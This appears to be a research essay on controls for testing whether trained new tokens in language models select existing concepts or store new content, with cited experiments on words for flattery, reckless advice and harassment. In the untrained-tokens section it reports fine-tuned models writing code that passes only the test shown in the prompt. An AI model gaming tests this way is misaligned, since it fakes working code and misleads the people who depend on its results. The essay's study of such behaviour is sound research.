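The information behind a behaviour comes partly from the vector and partly from the weights, and the split depends on whether the vector selects, assembles or stores. To select one of 1,000 concepts, a vector needs about 10 bits, and the weights supply the rest. To assemble a concept, it has to select several parts and specify how they fit together. To store something, it needs as many bits as the content's surprisal under the model, which came to thousands for a page or two of prose. The three cases have no sharp boundaries, because a long enough list of instructions for combining simple parts amounts to storing the result.

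If a word selects a concept the model already has, the model should be able to use the word to recall facts that the word's training data never mentioned. The Eiffel Tower experiment would be more convincing if the researchers had removed every reference to the builder from the article and Llama had still named him. The word should also need few training examples and work for kinds of questions that were absent from its training.

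Interfering with the parts could provide evidence for assembly. Berthon and colleagues could train a second copy of their model on every operation except marking odd and even digits. If the word for INV-POL relies on that operation, it should become much harder to train, while the word for SHIFT should be unaffected. On strings where the model adds 1 incorrectly, it should also tend to get INV-POL wrong in the matching places.

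If a new word's vectors store its content, arbitrary content should be as easy to train as sensible content, apart from the extra bits it needs. Llama's vectors for random words behave like this. Giving the word more vectors should improve results on its training examples but not elsewhere, and the vectors should contain little information beyond what was in those examples. If the content is simple enough, as with Zhong and colleagues' most common answers, the trained vectors should work even on a model with random weights.

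The flattery word that Hewitt and colleagues trained could still work by either selection or storage. Gemma could flatter before the word existed, but the vector might select Gemma's concept of flattery, or it might store a few habits, such as opening with a compliment and calling every question brilliant. Both would produce high flattery ratings on ordinary questions. The results should differ on a request where those habits don't fit, such as a letter to a vain employer who hates open praise. A model using its concept of flattery could find a subtler way to please him, while one following stored habits would begin by praising him openly.

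## Controls that separate what the model had from what training added

Ratings on ordinary questions can't show whether Gemma's word for flattery selects a concept or stores a few habits. Telling such explanations apart requires controls, which are versions of the experiment where only one explanation would still produce the result. Most of the useful controls come from work on classifiers and grammar, and few people have run them on neologisms.

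### Training on a meaningless rule

Hewitt and Liang call their check on classifiers a control task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. No language model can have learned these labels from ordinary text, so the classifier has to memorise them. A classifier that has memorised the label for "dog" will still get it right in a new sentence, so memorising pays off in the test. They then compare the two scores:

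selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results on activations from ELMo, an early language model:

| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three classifiers are equally accurate on the real task. But the large network can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the network to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made the random labels harder to learn.

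Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer mainly makes it easier to tell which word is which.

The same control would work for a new word. Suppose a researcher has trained a word for reckless advice and tests it by asking "Does this answer contain [new word]?" The embedding may only have memorised which kinds of answer got a "yes" in training. To test this, the researcher lists 200 topics, flips a coin for each, and trains another word that applies only to answers on the "heads" topics, which might include chess and plumbing. The question forms, the number of examples, the starting word and the training steps stay the same. The test uses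 new answers on the same topics, so that memorising which topics were heads helps.

The list takes 200 bits, which a single embedding in a mid-sized model can hold, so the researcher can't assume that training will fail to store it. The figures below are invented to show how to read the result:

| Trained token (invented figures) | Reckless advice | Coin-flip topics | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
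| One vector | 96% | 61% | 35 |
| Twenty vectors | 97% | 93% | 4 |

One vector could barely fit the arbitrary list, so the 96% on reckless advice is unlikely to have come from memorising. The frozen model probably computes most of the distinction. Twenty vectors could store nearly any list, so the 97% isn't evidence that the model already had the concept, though it might have.

For a word trained to change what the model writes, the meaningless rule could be to assign each topic by coin flip, then flatter the user on the heads topics and be blunt on the tails topics.

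No published experiment seems to run a control task on a neologism. The closest case with a trained input is *Probing via Prompting*, where a trained prompt learned randomly assigned parts of speech fairly well. But that prompt had 200 trained positions, which gave it far more capacity to memorise than a single embedding.

An experiment on grammar comes close to separating what the model had from what training added, though it wasn't designed to. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) added two new nouns to BERT and two related models and trained only the nouns' embeddings. "Thax" stood for the material in sentences such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door", and "gorx" for the thing it is sprayed onto. The models placed the nouns correctly in 98 to 100% of the training sentences. Across 78 other sentence structures, they did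 so 81 to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

They then invented a verb, "blork", with an arbitrary rule that six nouns could be its subject and six others its object. They chose nouns for which the models had no prior preference. When only the verb's embedding was trainable, the models couldn't learn the rule even for the training sentences.

Training one embedding captured a familiar role but not an arbitrary rule, which is the pattern a control task is designed to detect. But the comparison is imperfect. As *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) notes, BERT-type models use the same table for input and output, so training a new noun's embedding directly changes how likely the model is to predict that noun. The verb's embedding has to change the model's predictions for twelve other words, which is harder. These models are also small, and larger ones can store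 much more in a single vector.

### What a control score depends on

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task with random labels is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise the labels. The coin-flip topics have the same fault because they depend only on a list, whereas whether advice is reckless depends on what the answer recommends.

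The score also depends on the model. When *Probing via Prompting* repeated its random-label test on a GPT-2 with random weights, accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, about one point above the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The trained weights evidently helped the prompt memorise the random labels. A neologism relies on the frozen layers even more, so selectivity is more useful for comparing words within one model than for comparing models.

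A better control uses random labels that preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict which intermediate states from a model's chain of reasoning work when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a classifier could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. Position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, so any advantage on the real labels must come from something other than position. All 50 classifiers in the main comparison did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

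If reckless answers tend to be short, for instance, a researcher could group the answers by length and shuffle the labels within each group. A word trained on the shuffled labels can still use length but not recklessness. If it does as well as the original word, the original may have learned only length.

### Untrained tokens

A new token might affect a model because it is unfamiliar, or because it stands alone where a full instruction would normally appear. Africa and Holmes tested for these effects with two untrained tokens. The copied token has the embedding of "thing", which is also the starting point for their trained words. The random-row token has an embedding with a random direction and typical length.

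They put these tokens through the same later fine-tuning as the trained words. Each model got a LoRA correction trained on 5,000 examples, with the token as the whole system prompt for the answers that showed the unwanted behaviour. They then measured how far the token shifted the model's activations compared with no system prompt, and how much of that shift an ordinary token would produce in its place. The table gives the result for a typical ordinary token, out of 500 picked at random, with the range over the three models:

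| Token used in fine-tuning | Share of its effect that an ordinary token reproduced |
|---|---|
| Copied token | 77 to 100% |
| Random-row token | 45 to 98% |
| Trained word | 12 to 40% |

The models fine-tuned with the copied token respond mostly to having a one-token system prompt, almost regardless of which token it is. Most of the trained word's effect is specific to that word, which rules out the idea that any new token would have worked equally well.

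The models also behaved differently in one coding task, where the unwanted habit was to write code that passes only the test shown in the prompt. With no token in the prompt, models fine-tuned with the trained word did this on 4 to 6% of new problems, compared with 17 to 66% for the copied token and 18 to 63% for the random-row token. Fine-tuning had apparently tied the habit much more closely to the trained word than to the other two tokens, leaving less of it in the model's normal behaviour.

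But these measurements come from models that were fine-tuned with the token in the prompt, so the fine-tuning may have created the activations specific to the trained word, using the word as a marker. In the frozen models, some ordinary prompts moved the activations at least as far in the word's direction as the word itself did. The controls show that training the word affected the later fine-tuning, but they don't show that the original model had a concept of reckless advice.

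A word trained on topics chosen by coin flip might work equally well as a marker. Fine-tuning a model with such a word would show whether the trained word's advantage comes from its meaning or just from having been trained.

To learn about the original model, researchers should run the untrained tokens through every test on the frozen weights. A similar earlier comparison showed that OLMo's increased preference for reckless answers wasn't specific to the trained word.

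A single random row is a weak basis for comparison because it may happen to behave unusually. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares each meaningful category of tokens with 20 random sets that match it in frequency, spelling length, norm and other features. The chance of the real result beating all 20 by luck is 1/21, or just under 5%. Testing 20 random rows on a frozen model would take little compute, since they need no training.

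An untrained token can still carry information that the model uses, though. *Abstraction via exemplars?* mapped BERT's embeddings of familiar words in two dimensions, picked random points from the regions where different parts of speech cluster, and turned these points into embeddings for new tokens. Without any training of these embeddings, BERT used the tokens as the part of speech of their region more often than chance. This is evidence that the model had the categories before any new token was trained, because its frozen weights already treat anything in a given region as, say, a noun. A token copied from "thing" likewise carries whatever the model associates with "thing".

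### Other seeds and other starting words

A result from one trained word may be an accident of that training run. For the coding task on Qwen, Africa and Holmes trained several words from different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. The words scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on the questions used to check them. After fine-tuning with each word, the rate of the unwanted coding habit ranged from 0.044 to 0.137.

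The difference of 0.093 is much larger than the spread of 0.014 from repeating only the fine-tuning with the same word. So it came mostly from the words, although the check questions had given little sign of it. The words for sports and finance were more consistent. Two more words per model for each of these tasks gave rates within 0.011 of the original word's.

Two words can therefore pass the same test and still contain different information. If a researcher wants to draw conclusions from a word's description or nearest neighbours, those should also be similar across seeds, not just the behavioural score.

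Wilson and colleagues found broad agreement between runs. They trained their new nouns in 60 runs, using three models, four sets of training sentences and five random starts. The embedding of "thax" generally ended up closer to nouns for substances, and that of "gorx" closer to nouns for countable objects. The same broad distinction emerged whether the training sentences used "spray" or "load", which take different kinds of material. By contrast, vectors trained to memorise the same passage ended up scattered.

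Changing the starting word tests whether the result reflects the embedding's starting point rather than its training. Hewitt and colleagues trained each of their seven words from only one starting word, either "accurate" or "single", and some of the synonyms Gemma gave seemed to come from that starting word. A simple check would be to train each concept again from the other word. If Gemma still gave "unrivaled" as a synonym for the flattery word when training started from "accurate", the starting word "single" could no longer explain that synonym.

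A starting word related to the concept makes the results harder to interpret. Africa and Holmes tried starting a word at "dangerous" instead of "thing". On Gemma, the fine-tuned model then gave historical background, a harmless feature of the training answers, only 60% of the time, compared with 75 to 89% for words that started at "thing". The starting word can therefore affect more than the description. A word that starts at "dangerous" also has some of the concept before training, so its success is weaker evidence that training found the concept.

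Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, chose their starting embeddings more carefully. They tested whether two small French language models treat grammatical gender as a general category. They started each new noun at the average of the embeddings of a masculine and a feminine word with similar meanings, such as "bracelet" and "bague" (a ring). Before training, they checked which gender the models assigned to each noun, and chose ten that leaned masculine and ten that leaned feminine. They then trained the models on both genders for every noun, in separate runs.

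With this design, a noun's initial leaning can't explain both results. The models learned either gender from one or two sentences, although they remained more accurate on masculine nouns after ten. However, the researchers updated the whole embedding layer. Training changed the Transformer's embedding of "le", the masculine article, even when "le" hadn't appeared in the training sentences, so part of the learning took place outside the new noun's embedding.

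The same approach would suit a word for flattery. A researcher could start the word's embedding halfway between those of "flattering" and "blunt", measure its effect, and then train it once towards each.

### Pairs that differ only in the concept

A trained word may encode any difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Africa and Holmes's harassment words, for example, may encode a difference in register. When the models had to name the behaviour, these words scored only 0.44 on all three models. They also made little difference in the later fine-tuning. Without the token in the prompt, the models' harassment scores were 0.197 to 0.202 with the trained words and 0.203 to 0.211 with the copied token.

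To separate harassment from register, researchers could write four kinds of reply:

| | Harassing | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Crude language | An insult full of swear words | A friend's foul-mouthed congratulations |
| Polite language | A courteous letter with a veiled threat | A civil disagreement |

Each training pair should come from a single row, so that both replies have the same register. The test should include a polite threat and crude congratulations. A word that means harassment will match the threat, while one that means crude language will match the congratulations.

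A quick check before training is whether a simple program can separate the answers by counting words. Zhong and colleagues used such a program on their benchmark of facts. It named the right manufacturer for 62.0% of products, compared with 8.9% for always guessing the most common one, because it had learned patterns such as Chevrolet being the maker of the Chevrolet Impala. If word counts separate reckless from safe answers almost perfectly, a new word's success could also come from shallow patterns.

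Balancing a feature across the pairs may not have the intended effect. Africa and Holmes wanted to keep their words from becoming associated with the historical background in the fine-tuning answers, so in one version they balanced it across both sides of every pair. After fine-tuning, the models gave historical background less often than in the main experiments. On OLMo the share was 16 to 21%, compared with 27 to 49% for the original words. The cause is unclear and may be the later fine-tuning rather than the word, but the result is a reason to test for the unwanted association directly.

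### Prompt forms absent from training

If a word works only in the sentence it was trained on, its embedding may encode only how to use the word in that sentence. To rule this out, researchers can train the word in some grammatical constructions and test it in others. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) does this for "pilked", a made-up verb that behaves like "gave". It trains the verb's embedding on one construction, as in "gave Mary the book", then measures the probability the model assigns to the verb in the other, as in "gave the book to Mary".

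Tests like this can reveal shortcuts. After their frozen models failed to learn the rule for "blork", Wilson and colleagues trained all the weights and reached 76 to 89% accuracy on the training sentences. Accuracy was 64 to 80% on other active sentences with the same word order, but mostly below 50% on simple passives, where the object comes first. One model scored 21.4% on the passives. The models had apparently learned which nouns come before the verb rather than which nouns perform the action. These models were fully trained, but training a single embedding could produce the same reliance on word order.

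For neologisms, Africa and Holmes hold out two wordings of each question form. Memorising exact sentences therefore can't explain success on those wordings, but every form still appears in training. In a harder test in their pilot, words trained only on requests mostly failed when used as names. A fuller version would train the word on five of the six forms, test it on the sixth, and repeat for each form.

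If the new word works in a form that was absent from its training, that is strong evidence that the frozen layers treat its embedding as something general. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have the concept while the embedding suits only one grammatical role. Testing the English word in the same forms helps explain a failure. If "sycophancy" works in all six forms and the new word works in only one, the problem is with the new word's embedding.

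### The same information as text

Training might also seem to have taught the frozen model a skill it didn't have. Researchers can check this by giving the model the same information in ordinary text, as a name, a description or worked examples. If the text produces the behaviour, the frozen model could already do it when told what to do, and the new word only needed to supply an instruction. The trained vector might still store that instruction instead of selecting a concept the model already has.

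This is the only one of these controls that researchers often run on new words. For example, the full definitions of recasting showed that Llama could already rephrase pupils' mistakes.

A model may have a skill even when a text prompt fails to elicit it, as with XNOR in the experiment by Berthon and colleagues. A text prompt can also fail because the model is unused to the test format. The English labels of Africa and Holmes scored at most 0.77 on the training questions, but after LoRA training on the same pairs and questions they scored 1.00 in all six cases. LoRA could have added knowledge of the trait or could equally have taught the models how to answer such questions. A fairer text control would include a few solved questions in the prompt to show the model the format.

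### Calibration on known cases

All these controls assume that words for concepts the model has will behave differently from words for concepts it lacks. Researchers can test this by training words for concepts they already know the model has or lacks.

Researchers could use brevity or answering in French as concepts known to be present, because a plain English request reliably brings out either one. Concepts known to be absent are harder to find, since few people know everything a model was trained on. Arbitrary rules and invented facts are the safest choices, because nobody can have written about them beforehand. XNOR would be a poor choice, since a model that doesn't respond to the name may still have the operation.

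The real and invented towers of Sastre and Rosá come closest to such a calibration for new words, but two words are too few to estimate error rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher trains ten words for concepts the model already has and ten for arbitrary rules, then tests them in a prompt form absent from training. Nine of the concept words and two of the rule words work. Success in that form is then 4.5 times as likely for a concept the model already has (90% against 20%). If the researcher had given another concept a 50% chance of already being in the model, success would raise that to about 82%. If nine words in each group had worked, the test would not help the researcher tell where the content came from.

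The known cases should resemble the unknown one in difficulty and kind of behaviour. A calibration on brevity and random lists may not carry over to a subtle concept such as sycophancy.

| Claim | Control | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The word relies on a distinction the frozen model computes | Train 20 words on meaningless rules in the same format | The real word scores well above all 20 |
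| The word's effect comes from its training | Test the copied token and random rows on the frozen model | The untrained tokens have little or no effect |
| The finding isn't an accident of one run | Train the word again from other seeds | Behaviour, descriptions and neighbours all agree |
| The model's description reflects what the word learned | Train on the same pairs from unrelated starting words | The descriptions agree and don't resemble the starting words |
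| The word stands for the named concept | Separate the concept from features that usually accompany it | The word follows the concept when those features are absent |
| The word has a general meaning | Test it in prompt forms absent from training | It works there, as the English word does |
| The model already had the skill | Give the frozen model a description or examples as text | Text alone brings out the behaviour |
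| A test can tell present concepts from absent ones | Train words for concepts known to be present and known to be absent | The two groups get clearly different scores |
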